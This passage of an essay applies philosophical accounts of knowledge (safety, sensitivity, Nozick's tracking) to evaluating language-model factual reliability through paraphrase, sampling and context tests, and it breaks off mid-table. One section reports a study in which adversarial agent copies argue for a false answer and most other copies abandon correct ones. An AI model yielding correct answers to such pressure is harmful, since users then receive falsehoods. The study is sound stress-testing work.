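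Defenders of safety have three replies. Pritchard denies that the drinker knows, because in that setting something that looks and tastes like water could easily have been poisoned. Bogardus replies that the danger had passed before the drinker formed the belief: "One may be perfectly safe even if she very nearly was not." Williamson treats drinking pure water and drinking doctored water as different bases, so the worlds with the toxin don't count. Bogardus still concludes that knowledge need not be safe, but because of a different counterexample.

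The replies show how freely evaluators can decide what is close and what counts as the same basis. If they made these choices after seeing a model's results, they could call almost any answer safe or unsafe. Bogardus's point about timing also applies to models. A model might have learned the wrong date from slightly different training data, but once training has ended and it has learned the right one, that earlier risk doesn't make its present answers unsafe.

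### Can knowledge include luck?

Stephen Hetherington rejects the assumption behind the whole debate, that a belief true by luck cannot be knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* applies his proposal to Smith, who had good evidence for a belief about ten coins that was true only because of coins he didn't know about. Smith nearly had a false belief, and so nearly lacked knowledge. On Hetherington's view he still has knowledge, though of a poor kind that is less secure than usual.

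Pritchard replied in 2013 that people who call such cases knowledge may be confusing luck in getting evidence, like the bank teller's, with luck in being right, like Smith's. He and Hetherington debated the question again in 2024, and Hetherington's view remains a minority one.

An evaluator can measure luck without settling this dispute. Both sides agree that Smith ran an unusually high risk of being wrong, but disagree about whether to call the result knowledge. A benchmark that reports how easily a model could have answered wrongly is useful on either view. The dispute matters only if the benchmark sorts answers into "known" and "not known". Even then, Hetherington's proposal would not count blind guesses as knowledge, because it still requires good evidence.

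### Pritchard's argument against trusting generative AI

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, applies safety directly to AI systems. The argument has four premises:

1. It is appropriate to trust a source of information only if the source could not easily be in error.
2. A source can be right with high probability and still easily be in error.
3. Generative AI is a source of this kind.
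4. A belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false.

It follows that someone who believes a claim only because it came from generative AI does not know it. Pritchard accepts that people can gain knowledge with the help of AI if they check its output independently, and that future systems might be safe. The paper also argues that AI cannot merit the kind of trust we place in people, because it has no beliefs to report sincerely, but the four premises don't depend on this argument.

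**Trust requires safety.** Pritchard's main example is a parachute, and nobody would trust one that could easily fail to open. But the consequences of a parachute failing are unusually bad. Pritchard also lists a golfer's weather app among the objects that people trust, and tomorrow's forecast could easily be wrong. Either the golfer should not trust the app, or how much safety trust requires depends on what is at stake. The second seems more plausible, and it would make some uses of generative AI appropriate and others not.

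**Safety differs from statistical reliability.** Pritchard imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. It is statistically reliable but unsafe. He adds that parachutists carry a reserve so that a failure could not easily happen, not because the main parachute has a low success rate. But the reserve example doesn't separate safety from reliability, because a reserve also improves the odds. If each parachute independently fails once in 100 jumps, both fail once in 10,000.

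A cleaner comparison uses two stores of 100 parachutes. In one, every parachute has the flaw and fails on 1% of jumps. In the other, 99 are sound and one never opens. A parachute taken at random from either store has a 1% chance of failing. But 99 of the parachutes in the second store could not easily fail, and an inspection might find the bad one. This supports Pritchard's distinction and shows why a source's overall error rate cannot establish that every one of its answers is unsafe.

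**Generative AI is unsafe.** Pritchard points out that models fabricate facts and even sources, and attributes this to what Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference". On this account, models usually give true answers because they have learned to imitate expert responses, but whether an answer is true plays no part in the process. They therefore produce falsehoods easily and in surprising places.

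This shows that some answers are unsafe. It shows that all of them are only if "the output of generative AI" counts as a single basis. A model that invents a reference to an obscure paper may still name the capital of France correctly on every run, however the question is worded. Pritchard uses a narrower basis for newspapers. He counts lottery results in a respected newspaper as safe because newspapers take great care over those results, even if they make mistakes on other pages. By the same reasoning, a model's answers about capital cities can be safe even if its references to obscure papers are not.

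Pritchard could reply that users can't tell which of a model's answers are dependable. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he has argued elsewhere that people need not be able to identify their own method correctly, so he can't easily require users to recognise the difference. A better defence is that the same indifferent process produces every answer. Even so, a single process can be dependable on some questions and not on others. Most people, for example, always remember their own name but only sometimes remember a former neighbour's.

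Pritchard's evidence for indifference is also incomplete. He notes that models usually withdraw a false statement when a user challenges it, but he doesn't compare this with how readily they withdraw true ones. Withdrawing both equally readily would suggest indifference, whereas withdrawing mainly false statements would suggest that truth does affect what they say.

Some of the evidence is also old. Pritchard cites a 2019 study by Su and colleagues to show that tiny changes to an image's pixels can ruin a model's description of it, but the study attacked image classifiers, not generative models. Su and colleagues also searched for pixel changes that would cause errors. A change too small to see can still be very unlikely to happen unless someone looks for it, so it is unclear whether such errors could easily happen in ordinary use.

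Current models still make mistakes, but they abstain much more selectively than an indifferent source would. Gemini 4 Carbon's AA-Omniscience results from November 2026 imply that only about 8% of its full answers were wrong, on questions chosen to be hard. We can't tell from this figure which correct answers were safe, because that depends on how the errors were distributed and on what the model would have answered under slightly different conditions.

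**Knowledge requires safety.** Neta and Rohrbaugh, Bogardus, and Hetherington dispute this premise. Rejecting it would block the conclusion about knowledge but not the one about trust.

The paper's argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one in its title. A high success rate doesn't by itself entitle someone to trust a given answer, and whether they can gain knowledge from that answer depends on the model and the kind of question.

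Palermos (2015), in *Could reliability naturally imply safety?*, argues that reliability and safety are less separate than Pritchard thinks, because genuine cognitive abilities are also safe. His explanation, inspired by evolution, is plausible for abilities such as sight, since an ability that worked only under one exact set of conditions would have been of little use to our ancestors. Pritchard is sceptical, but replies mainly that the 2026 argument concerns reliability in the purely statistical sense.

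Training also selects for success over many varied examples, so a similar argument might apply to models. But it would apply only where training rewarded right answers under many different conditions, since training that rewarded guessing would have selected for guessing.

### Which possibilities are close for a model

To test a model for safety, an evaluator has to replace "close possible worlds" with conditions they can vary. There are four obvious candidates.

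| What varies | Example | When the variation is close |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | The same prompt run again at temperature 1 | When users receive sampled answers |
| Wording | "Where was she born?" or "What is her birthplace?" | Whenever users write their own questions |
| Context | An earlier conversation, an attached document or different system instructions | When people ask the question in the middle of other work |
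| Model version | An update to the same product | When the result should apply to the product and not just to one version |

Which variations count as close depends on how people will use the model, not on any fact about the model itself. A company that sends one fixed prompt to one fixed model with greedy decoding can ignore other samples and wordings. The developer of a public chatbot can't, because users will phrase the same question in thousands of ways. Misleading prompts also count as close if some users are likely to try to mislead the chatbot, but not if only a system's own developers can query it.

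Evaluators should state the intended use and choose the variations before they see any results. Different users may reasonably want different variations, so reporting results for each kind separately is more informative than combining them into one verdict.

Following Pritchard's weaker reading, an evaluator could allow no wrong answers across repeated runs and trivial changes of wording, but tolerate a few when the question comes at the end of a long and distracting document. Abstentions would not count as errors in either case, although the evaluator would want to report them separately. The next section covers experiments on paraphrase consistency, which test the variation that matters to most users.

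### The right name by a narrow margin

A model can give the right answer every time and still come close to giving a wrong one. Suppose a model is asked who designed a certain bridge, and it assigns a probability of 0.34 to the right name and 0.31 to a wrong one. The rest is spread thinly over many other names, and every name is a single token. An evaluator who sends the same prompt 100 times with greedy decoding will get 100 correct answers.

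The answer is safe if only exact repetitions count as close variations, but not if the operator might switch to sampling. At temperature 1, the model would give the right name on 34% of runs and its rival on 31%. Even at temperature 0.2, the probabilities become proportional to 0.34⁵ and 0.31⁵, so the model would give the right name about 61% of the time and the rival about 39%.

A change of wording could also reverse the order while the model still uses greedy decoding. The gap between the scores of the two names, before the model turns them into probabilities at temperature 1, is

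ln(0.34/0.31) ≈ 0.09.

Any rewording that raises the wrong name's score by more than 0.09 relative to the right name's will change the answer. Suppose, for illustration, that rewordings shift the gap between the two scores by normally distributed amounts with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The wrong name would then score higher in about 43% of wordings. If the probabilities had been 0.90 and 0.05, the gap would have been about 2.9, and the same shifts would almost never have reversed it.

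This model answers correctly each time, but only by a narrow margin. Scoring only for correctness would not distinguish it from the model with the wide margin, and neither would repeating the same prompt. An evaluator with access to the probabilities could see the narrow margin directly. Without them, the evaluator has to vary the conditions and record whether the answer changes.

A wide margin shows that the model scores one answer well above the alternatives for this prompt, but it doesn't prove safety. Rewording the prompt might change which answer scores highest. The margin could also come from a shortcut that would fail on a similar question.

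### What a success rate can show

The share of variations that a model answers correctly is evidence about whether it could easily have been wrong, but it is not the same thing as safety, partly for statistical reasons. A model with a 14% chance of error on each variation of a question would still answer 20 independent variations correctly about 5% of the time, so 20 correct answers make an error rate that high hard to rule out. Ruling out a 1% error rate with the same confidence takes about 300 independent variations, and more in practice, because rewordings of one question are too similar to be independent.

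Averages over different questions are even less informative. Suppose one model always answers the same 95 of 100 questions correctly and the other five incorrectly, while another has a 95% chance of answering each question correctly on any run. Both have an expected accuracy of 95%. The first model's correct answers are safe with respect to repeated runs, like the sound parachutes in the second store, but on the strict reading none of the second model's are. Asking each question many times would distinguish the two models, but a single pass through the benchmark would not.

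Sampling creates a further problem for the strict reading. At any temperature above zero, the model gives every token some probability, so a wrong answer is always possible. If every possible sample counted as close, no sampled answer could be safe, even one with a one-in-a-trillion chance of error. An evaluator therefore has to set a probability below which errors don't count. That makes the test workable, but it brings back the probabilistic idea of risk that the lottery example was meant to exclude.

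The lottery also shows that a nearly perfect success rate doesn't guarantee safety. Someone who declares every ticket a loser will be wrong once in a billion tickets, and no realistic test would find the error. The newspaper is safer, despite its higher error rate, because the people who produce it check the results. For a model, the equivalent would be evidence about why its answer is right, such as a record that it took the answer from a good source.

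## Consistency under paraphrase as a test of safety

People who want the same fact often ask for it in different words. If a model answers one of them correctly and another wrongly, the correct answer was not safe, because an ordinary change in wording would have led the model to a wrong one. To measure paraphrase consistency, an evaluator writes several versions of each question with the same meaning, asks the model each one and compares the answers.

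*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model with real knowledge should pass such a test because confidence in an answer should depend on the state of the world, which rewording the question does not change. A model whose confidence changes with the wording must be responding to something besides the fact. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), a paper on generating paraphrases, treats failure on paraphrases as a practical sign of unstable knowledge, because it is hard to determine directly whether a model knows something.

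### Early tests of stored facts

The method grew out of attempts to extract facts from language models. In 2019 Fabio Petroni and colleagues introduced LAMA, a test made of sentences with a missing word, and showed that models could supply facts without an external source. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues asked models for the same facts in different words and found that their answers were often inconsistent.

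*Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Model Knowledge* (Wang, Haddow and colleagues, 2023) repeated the exercise with 12 larger models and more varied prompts. Vicuna-7b named the right country for 73% of places when asked a question, but for only 35% when asked to complete a sentence. When a loosely related name came before the question, its accuracy fell to 17%. Another model, BLOOMZ-1b1, correctly rejected 99.9% of false statements about where places are, but accepted only 0.1% of true ones. It called almost everything false, so its correct answers did not come from knowing where the places are.

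Wang and colleagues also proposed a score, MONITOR, that uses the model's probabilities instead of its final answers. They put the correct answer in front of the question, which makes the model likely to repeat it, and record the probability of that answer. They then reword the question without the hint, or put a misleading word in front of it, and measure how much the probability changes. In their example, the probability of "Switzerland" drops from 0.49 to 0.01. MONITOR combines the average changes from rewording and from misleading words, so a lower score is better.

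Such a score can detect that the right answer's margin is shrinking before the answer changes, but it requires access to the model's probabilities. It also had a correlation of 0.846 with average accuracy across prompts, so it adds little to accuracy for ranking models. Paraphrase tests are more informative about individual questions.

### One question in many wordings

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on samples from four benchmarks. SimpleQA and TruthfulQA contain factual questions, which in TruthfulQA are about common misconceptions. GSM8K and MATH-500 contain mathematics problems.

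GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, following hints such as "reorder the clauses" or "use a casual tone". The researchers discarded any version that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. They kept the rest only if GPT-4.1-mini judged that the two versions asked for the same information and a second model found that each implied the other. Five human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic verdicts in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark. All models used greedy decoding, so differences between answers came from the wording, not random sampling.

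Let c(i, j) be 1 if the model answers wording j of question i correctly and 0 otherwise, where wording 0 is the original. Each measure computes one number per question from these values and averages it over all questions. The last column gives the results for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA.

| Measure | Value for question i | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | c(i, 0) | 38.3% |
| Average accuracy | the mean of c(i, j) over all wordings | 37.4% |
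| Majority accuracy | 1 if "correct" is the most common grade | 38.4% |
| Strict accuracy | the minimum of c(i, j) | 25.0% |
| Any-wording accuracy | the maximum of c(i, j) | 49.2% |

The first three figures are very close, but on 13.9% of the questions, the most common grade across paraphrases differs from the grade for the original wording. Faghih and colleagues also report that 29.7% of questions receive mixed grades, although a breakdown in their appendix implies a figure of about 39%.

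These changes barely show up in accuracy because the gains and losses cancel. GPT-4.1 answered about 398 of 1,040 questions correctly in the original wording. Under majority grading, it loses about 45 of these and gains about 46 of the other 642, for a net change of one question.

This balance also counts against the explanation that GPT-4.1 got its score simply by memorising the published questions, because it should then do better on the original wordings than on the paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues point out that models often fail on the original and succeed on a paraphrase, which memorisation alone would not explain.

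Instability was lower on the other benchmarks. GPT-4.1's most common grade differed from its original grade on 9.1% of TruthfulQA questions, 4.9% of MATH-500 problems and 3.1% of GSM8K problems. Six Qwen 3 models can answer with or without longer reasoning first. With it, all six were more stable on TruthfulQA, but four were less stable on SimpleQA. A plausible reason is that reasoning can help a model avoid a misconception or check a calculation, but can't supply an obscure date that the model never stored.

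### Not every change is an error

SimpleQA grades abstentions separately from wrong answers, so a changed grade doesn't always mean that a right answer became wrong. In GPT-4.1's results, about 145 of the 1,040 questions changed grade. The model gained or lost a correct answer on 91 of these, and on the other 54 or so it moved between a wrong answer and an abstention. Some of the 45 correct answers it lost may also have become abstentions.

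This matters because only a wrong answer counts against safety, whereas a single abstention is enough to fail a question under strict accuracy. GPT-4.1's strict accuracy of 25.0% means that about 65% of its originally correct answers stayed correct in every wording, but the remaining 35% were not necessarily unsafe.

Strict accuracy can be misleading for a cautious model such as GPT-4o. GPT-4o fell from 19.8% correct on the original wordings to 7.6% on the strict measure, which looks much worse than GPT-4.1's fall. But under majority grading its wrong answers also fell, from 24.4% to 18.1%, while abstentions rose from 55.8% to 65.6%. Many of the points it lost on the strict measure probably reflect caution. A measure closer to safety would count the questions that a model answers correctly in the original wording and never answers wrongly in another.

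Strict accuracy also depends on how many wordings an evaluator tries. A model with a 95% chance of answering each wording correctly, independently of the others, would get eight out of eight right 66% of the time and twenty out of twenty right 36% of the time. Two strict scores are therefore comparable only if they are based on similar numbers of wordings.

Faulty paraphrases can also make a model look unstable. Annotators disagreed with the automatic verdict on 3.1% of the SimpleQA pairs. If each of eight paraphrases independently had a 3.1% chance of asking something different, about 22% of questions would have at least one faulty version. A model that knew every fact might fail some of those questions. The true share is probably lower, because annotators make mistakes too and a slight change in meaning often leaves the answer the same.

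Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with a stricter filter, under which GPT-5 also had to approve each paraphrase. They conclude that the pattern survives. It does for weak models such as GPT-3.5, whose rate of changed grades stayed at about 12.7%. But the rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. The stricter filter also left slightly fewer paraphrases per problem, which could explain some of the drop, but faulty paraphrases may well have caused a third or more of the apparent changes in these stronger models. Measured inconsistency depends more on the quality of the paraphrases when the model is better.

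### Does one correct answer reveal hidden knowledge?

GPT-4.1 answered 49.2% of the SimpleQA questions correctly in at least one wording, compared with its original accuracy of 38.3%. Faghih and colleagues interpret any-wording accuracy as an approximate upper limit on what the model knows but can't always retrieve. They argue that even one correct answer is strong evidence of knowledge, because a model with thousands of cities to choose from is very unlikely to name the capital of France by chance.

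This argument depends on models guessing blindly, but in practice they make educated guesses. GPT-5-mini's extra guesses on SimpleQA succeeded about 9% of the time. If a model guesses independently on six wordings of a question, the same number of tries as in FAITH, and each guess has a 10% chance of success, it will be right at least once 47% of the time. With twenty wordings the figure is 88%, so an evaluator can raise any-wording accuracy just by writing more paraphrases.

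GPT-4.1's results contain evidence of both hidden knowledge and guessing. Of the 642 questions it did not answer correctly in the original wording, it answered about 131 correctly in at least one paraphrase. On 46 of these, "correct" was the most common grade. A model guessing with a 10% success rate would almost never achieve that, so the original wording probably failed to bring out something the model knew.

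On the other 85 questions, correct answers were in the minority, and chance could explain nearly all of them. If a model has a 2% chance of guessing each wording correctly, it will get at least one of eight independent wordings right on 15% of questions, slightly more than GPT-4.1 did. Guesses at similar wordings are not fully independent, so the success rate would have to be somewhat higher, but it would still be well within what models achieve by guessing. Reporting how many wordings of each question a model gets right would help to separate the two explanations, because luck is much less likely to produce correct answers in most wordings.

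Faghih and colleagues also tried to recover the hidden knowledge. They told models to write several paraphrases of a SimpleQA question, use them to understand it better, and then give one answer or say that they did not know. Correct answers rose for six of the seven models, which the paper presents as an improvement. The table also shows the change in wrong answers and the net effect if each error subtracts one point.

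| Model | Change in correct answers | Change in wrong answers | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +3.1 | +28.7 | −25.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | +2.4 | +0.2 | +2.2 |
| GPT-4o | −2.5 | −6.6 | +4.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | +1.8 | +14.8 | −13.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.0 | +7.1 | −6.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.6 | +19.4 | −18.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | +1.3 | +28.0 | −26.7 |

All figures are percentage points. In five of the seven models, errors rose much more than correct answers. GPT-3.5 attempted an extra 32% of the questions and got about one in ten of them right, which is what educated guessing would produce. Only GPT-4.1 gained correct answers with almost no increase in errors. GPT-4o was the only model that did worse when only correct answers counted, but it improved most when errors were penalized, because it abstained more. For most of these models, writing paraphrases seems to have increased guessing more than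 it improved recall.

### Changing the context

An evaluator can add a sentence before a question instead of rewording it. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) argue in *Is This Your Final Answer?* that this avoids accidentally changing the question's meaning, which paraphrasing can do. For example, they add "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. The added sentence is on the same topic but doesn't help answer the question.

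A language model wrote these sentences, and the researchers checked that they did not help or mislead the models. On a statistics benchmark, adding them did not systematically raise or lower the models' performance. In a separate check, about 96% of the sentences were classified as belonging to the intended type of task.

Wu and colleagues took 30 answers to each question without an added sentence and 30 with one, all at temperature 1. Their score, which they call C3, is

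1 − D(answers without added context, answers with added context),

where D is a distance between the two sets of answers, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A high score means that the added context hardly changed what the model tends to answer. Computing the score doesn't require the correct answers, so Wu and colleagues could then test whether it predicts them.

They measured this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score that is no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

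On SimpleQA Verified, the behaviour of 16 models under small changes indicated their reliability much better than their stated confidence did. Averaged over the models, C3 had an AUROC of 0.823, compared with 0.792 for agreement among repeated answers to the same prompt and 0.773 for agreement across paraphrases. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.490, slightly worse than chance.

C3's advantage over repeated sampling is modest, and it disappears for several of the stronger models. Repeated sampling did better than C3 on GPT-4.1 (0.762 to 0.742) and on both Gemini models in the study. C3's lead came mainly from open models such as Gemma 3 27B, where it scored 0.754 against 0.675. All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the method's value for current models is uncertain.

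When correct answers are rare, a score can also have a good AUROC and still rank many wrong answers near the top. Most of these models got most SimpleQA questions wrong. If someone accepted only answers above a C3 cut-off, only about 39% of the accepted answers would be correct, averaged over all possible cut-offs.

A more basic difference between C3 and safety is that C3 measures whether context shifts the distribution of answers, and a distribution can stay the same while containing many errors. If a model names the right architect half the time and a wrong one the other half, with or without the added sentence, the distance between the two distributions is zero. In principle the model gets a perfect score, even though its correct answers could easily have been wrong. Checking whether repeated answers agree would detect this, so an evaluator should report how varied the answers are as well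 as how much they shift.

### Keeping an answer under disagreement

Context can push a model toward a wrong answer. Users may dispute what it says, and in systems where several AI agents work together, one agent may repeat another's mistake. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how well models keep correct answers under this pressure.

Researchers had ten copies of a model discuss a factual question for 16 rounds. In some runs, one or three of the copies were adversaries, instructed to argue for the same plausible false answer. After each round, the researchers asked each of the other copies the question in a call that the rest of the group could not see. Without an adversary, only 0.6% of the copies ended with the false answer. One adversary raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%.

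Before the discussion, Tencent's HY3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B each answered 85% of the questions in one dataset correctly. After a discussion with three adversaries, HY3 ended with the false answer on 25% of the questions it had first answered correctly, and GPT-OSS-120B did so on 80%. An evaluation that only counted correct answers to isolated questions would have rated the two models as equal.

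Because they studied only six models, Huang and colleagues describe this as "an existence result". It shows that accuracy and resistance to pressure don't always go together, but not how often this happens. The private question also invited agents to consider the discussion, so some may have been reporting the group's answer. When the researchers asked the agents for their own view instead, the share with a false answer across all models and datasets fell only from 58.8% to 53.1%, so summarising the group explains little of the effect.

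*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) reports a related result for GPT-OSS models that had already adopted a false answer. The models gave a false answer in 13 of 32 cases after a conversation with social pressure, compared with 1 of 32 after a neutral one. The paper calls the comparison descriptive because there were too few cases to meet the standard set in advance. It also describes a remedy based on consistency. When a model changes its answer, the system asks it the original question and a paraphrase in two fresh conversations, and restores the answer if the two replies agree.

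It is less clear that giving in to pressure shows that the original answer was unsafe. Safety concerns what the model would have answered on the same basis. After three participants have confidently named another city, the model has new testimony as well as its memory, and a person might reasonably have doubts too. Someone can know a fact and later be talked out of it. It therefore seems better to report resistance to disagreement separately from paraphrase consistency. Evaluators should still measure it for systems in which users or other agents are likely to argue, because the people who rely on those systems will receive the answers the model gives after the argument.

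### Results for late-2026 models

Current models are much more stable than those in the studies above, at least on questions that are easy for them. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) gives results for several models released in late 2026, comparing accuracy on one run with two stricter scores. The first requires a model to answer the same question correctly four times, and the second requires it to answer every question in a family of related ones correctly. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

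| Model and effort | One run | Same question, four times | Whole family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, extra high | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 94.9% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, extra high | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, low | 96.9% | 96.0% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

At its highest setting, GPT-6.2 Astra almost always succeeds again on a question it has already answered correctly. Asking it different questions from the same family reveals more failures. Much of this increase is expected because each family has four questions. A model that passes each question 97.5% of the time would pass all four about 90% of the time if its failures were spread at random, close to the actual 92.4%.

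Every model in the table answered at least one question in every family correctly. The failures were therefore isolated mistakes on questions closely related to ones the models could answer, and a test with only one question per family would have missed many of them.

More reasoning raised GPT-6.2 Astra's family score by 18 points but made no clear difference for Gemini 4 Neon, so it does not reliably raise scores across models. Related questions can also differ in more than their wording, and all these models score almost perfectly on single questions. The results show that strict scores can still separate models when ordinary accuracy hardly does, but not how consistent the same models are on obscure facts, where they are more likely to guess.

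### Consistent errors and stable shortcuts

A model can also be consistently wrong. For repeated runs, *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the answer from greedy decoding and 15 further samples at temperature 0.5 all mean the same thing and are wrong. This definition can be extended to paraphrases by requiring the same wrong answer across wordings as well as runs.

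Consistent errors may be common. In Faghih and colleagues' results, GPT-4.1 was wrong in every wording on at least 24% of the SimpleQA questions, about as many as it got right in every wording. This minimum follows from their appendix breakdown, after allowing for every question on which the model first abstained. Their grades don't show whether the model repeated one wrong answer or gave several, so the share of questions on which it gave the same wrong answer every time could be lower.

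Consistent errors are most harmful when someone relies on agreement instead of checking the answer. The remedy in *Knowledge After Collapse*, for instance, would restore a wrong answer if the model gave it in both fresh conversations. Wu and colleagues found that agreement among repeated answers badly overstated accuracy on SimpleQA Verified. When treated as a probability of being right, it missed the actual accuracy by 39 percentage points on average, compared with 17 for C3. A benchmark with an answer key avoids this problem because it marks an error wrong however often the model repeats it.

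*KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines consistency with an answer key. It sorts a model's knowledge of each question into five types: consistent and correct, conflicting but including the correct answer, absent, conflicting and wrong, and consistent and wrong. The researchers collect 100 answers across 20 paraphrases of the question and apply statistical tests. If most responses are invalid, or the valid ones are spread evenly over the options, they class the knowledge as absent. Otherwise they remove the less common options and test whether one of those remaining is clearly ahead.

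The method separates cases that a single measure of uncertainty would not distinguish. A model that divides its answers 45%, 45% and 10% among three options has almost the same entropy, a standard measure of spread, as one that divides them 60%, 20% and 20%, even though only the second model favours one answer. Xiao and colleagues tested nine open models on four datasets and found consistent knowledge, right or wrong, more often than conflicting knowledge.

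However, "consistent" has a weak meaning here. The model that gives its favourite answer 60% of the time would count as consistent and correct if that answer were right, although it gives another answer 40% of the time. Its correct answers are not safe. KScope identifies what a model tends to answer, and an evaluator testing safety also has to report how often the model answers differently.

A stable shortcut is harder to catch than a consistent error, because it can pass even when answers are checked against a key. The model that infers birthplaces from surnames, for example, is right 95% of the time. If it uses the surname however the question is worded, its original, strict and any-wording accuracy will all be 95%, and the gap between the best and worst cases, which Faghih and colleagues use as a sign of unreliability, will be zero. Adding more paraphrases would not expose the shortcut,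 because they would all contain the same surname.

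## Sensitivity and counterfactual tests: would the answer change if the fact did?

A model that guesses a person's country of birth from their surname would give the same answer if the person had been born elsewhere. Rewording the question can't expose this shortcut, but changing the facts might. Philosophers call a belief sensitive if the believer would not hold it if it were false. To test for sensitivity, an evaluator has to change the fact, or something that can stand in for it, and see whether the answer changes.

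### Nozick's conditions

Robert Nozick built a theory of knowledge around this idea in 1981. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged reprint, gives four conditions for a person to know that p:

1. p is true.
2. The person believes that p.
3. If p were false, the person would not believe it.
4. If p were true, the person would believe it.

A belief that meets conditions 3 and 4 "tracks the truth". Someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock fails condition 3, because they would have formed the same belief a few minutes later, when it would have been false.

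Unlike the first two conditions, condition 4 concerns situations that differ slightly from the actual one but in which p is still true. In an example Nozick takes from Gilbert Harman, a dictator is killed and the newspapers report it, but then all the country's media falsely deny it. One person misses the denials and goes on believing that the dictator is dead. Nozick thinks this person doesn't know it, because they would have stopped believing it if they had heard the denials.

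Strict accuracy counts abstentions as failures. Unlike safety, condition 4 gives a reason to do this. If a model answers a question correctly in one wording but abstains in another, it has failed to give the answer in the second wording even though the fact hasn't changed.

Nozick also had to allow for different ways of forming a belief. Alspector-Kelly's *Epistemic Closure* describes a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her he was fine, so she would still believe he was well. Yet she seems to know he is well, because she can see him. Nozick responded by holding the method fixed, just as the definition of safety holds the basis of a belief fixed. If the grandson were ill and looked it, she would not conclude from looking at him that he was well.

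### The rubbish chute

A belief is safe if it is true in the close situations where the person holds it. It is sensitive if the person would not hold it in the nearest situation where it is false, however remote that situation is.

A case used by Jonathan Vogel and Ernest Sosa shows that a belief can be safe without being sensitive. Someone in a high-rise drops a bag of rubbish down the chute and a little later believes that it is in the basement. Bags almost never get stuck, so the belief is safe. But if this bag had got stuck, the person would still believe it was in the basement, so the belief is insensitive.

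The surname shortcut can also produce answers that are safe but not sensitive. "Sweden" is a safe answer about Astrid Lindgren if the evaluator considers only that question, but a model relying on her name would probably have given it even if she had been born in Chicago to Swedish parents.

Most people would say that the person knows the rubbish is in the basement, which suggests that knowledge doesn't require sensitivity. Kelly Becker defends the requirement by arguing that the person knows only that the bag is very probably there. Kevin Wallbridge argues that the belief is sensitive. If the bag weren't in the basement, the most likely reason might be that the person had never dropped it, and then they wouldn't believe it was there. Becker's reply implies that we don't know many of the things we ordinarily think we know. Wallbridge's reply depends on how much of the past we may change when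 we imagine the belief being false.

### Zebras and red barns

Sensitivity also conflicts with closure, the principle that if someone knows one thing and believes another because it follows from the first, they also know the second. Fred Dretske's example is a visitor looking at a zebra in a zoo. The visitor's belief that the animal is a zebra is sensitive, because if it weren't a zebra it would be, say, a rhino, and the visitor wouldn't take it for a zebra. If the animal is a zebra, it is not a mule painted to look like one. But the visitor's belief that it is not a painted mule is insensitive, because a well-painted mule would look the same.

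Nozick welcomed this result as an answer to scepticism, because it means we can know that we have hands even if we don't know that we are not handless brains in vats. Critics think nobody could sensibly assert both claims. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* quotes Dretske's defence that giving up closure was not his aim but a consequence of a plausible requirement for evidence, that a good reason for believing something is one you would not have if it were false.

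Saul Kripke found a worse problem for the sensitivity test. Suppose a region has many fake barns, none of them red, and some real barns that are red. A driver who doesn't know about the fakes sees a red barn. If it weren't a red barn, it wouldn't look like one, so the belief "that's a red barn" is sensitive. But if it weren't a barn, it would be a fake of some other colour, and the driver would still think it was a barn. By this test, the driver would know that it is a red barn without knowing that it is a barn.

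Defenders reply that the driver inferred "barn" from "red barn", and would not have had that basis when looking at a fake of another colour. Both beliefs then count as sensitive. Alspector-Kelly objects that this reply is wrong about both beliefs, because someone who is surrounded by fake barns and doesn't know that the red ones are real doesn't seem to know that they are looking at a barn, or that it is a red barn.

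These are objections to sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge, and an evaluator can test what a model's answer depends on without accepting that requirement. But the objections show that a test result depends heavily on which alternative the evaluator picks. For example, the zoo visitor passes if the alternative is a rhino but fails if it is a painted mule.

### Why nobody can run the test directly

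An evaluator can't change Germany's capital and then ask the model again. If Germany moved its capital tomorrow, a model without a search tool would still answer "Berlin", because its training is over. On a strict reading, its answer is insensitive in the same way as the belief about the rubbish.

The test is more useful if the past changes too, as in Wallbridge's version. If Germany had chosen Bonn as its capital in 1990, a vast number of documents would have included that fact, and a model that had learned the capital from them would answer "Bonn". An evaluator wants to distinguish that model from one that had simply picked the largest city, which would still answer "Berlin".

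*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) describes truth-tracking as a matter of whether the relevant fact can affect the output. When a model makes up a plausible citation from the usual pattern of citations, no fact about the literature has shaped the result. When it writes a function, runs it and corrects it after a failed test, facts about whether the code works do affect the output. The paper distinguishes this modest notion from Nozick's, which sets conditions on knowledge.

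A fact influences a model's answer from memory through the documents that report it and the model's training on those documents. The available tests interfere with different parts of this route.

| Test | What changes | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast pair | A detail of the question | Whether the answer depends on that detail |
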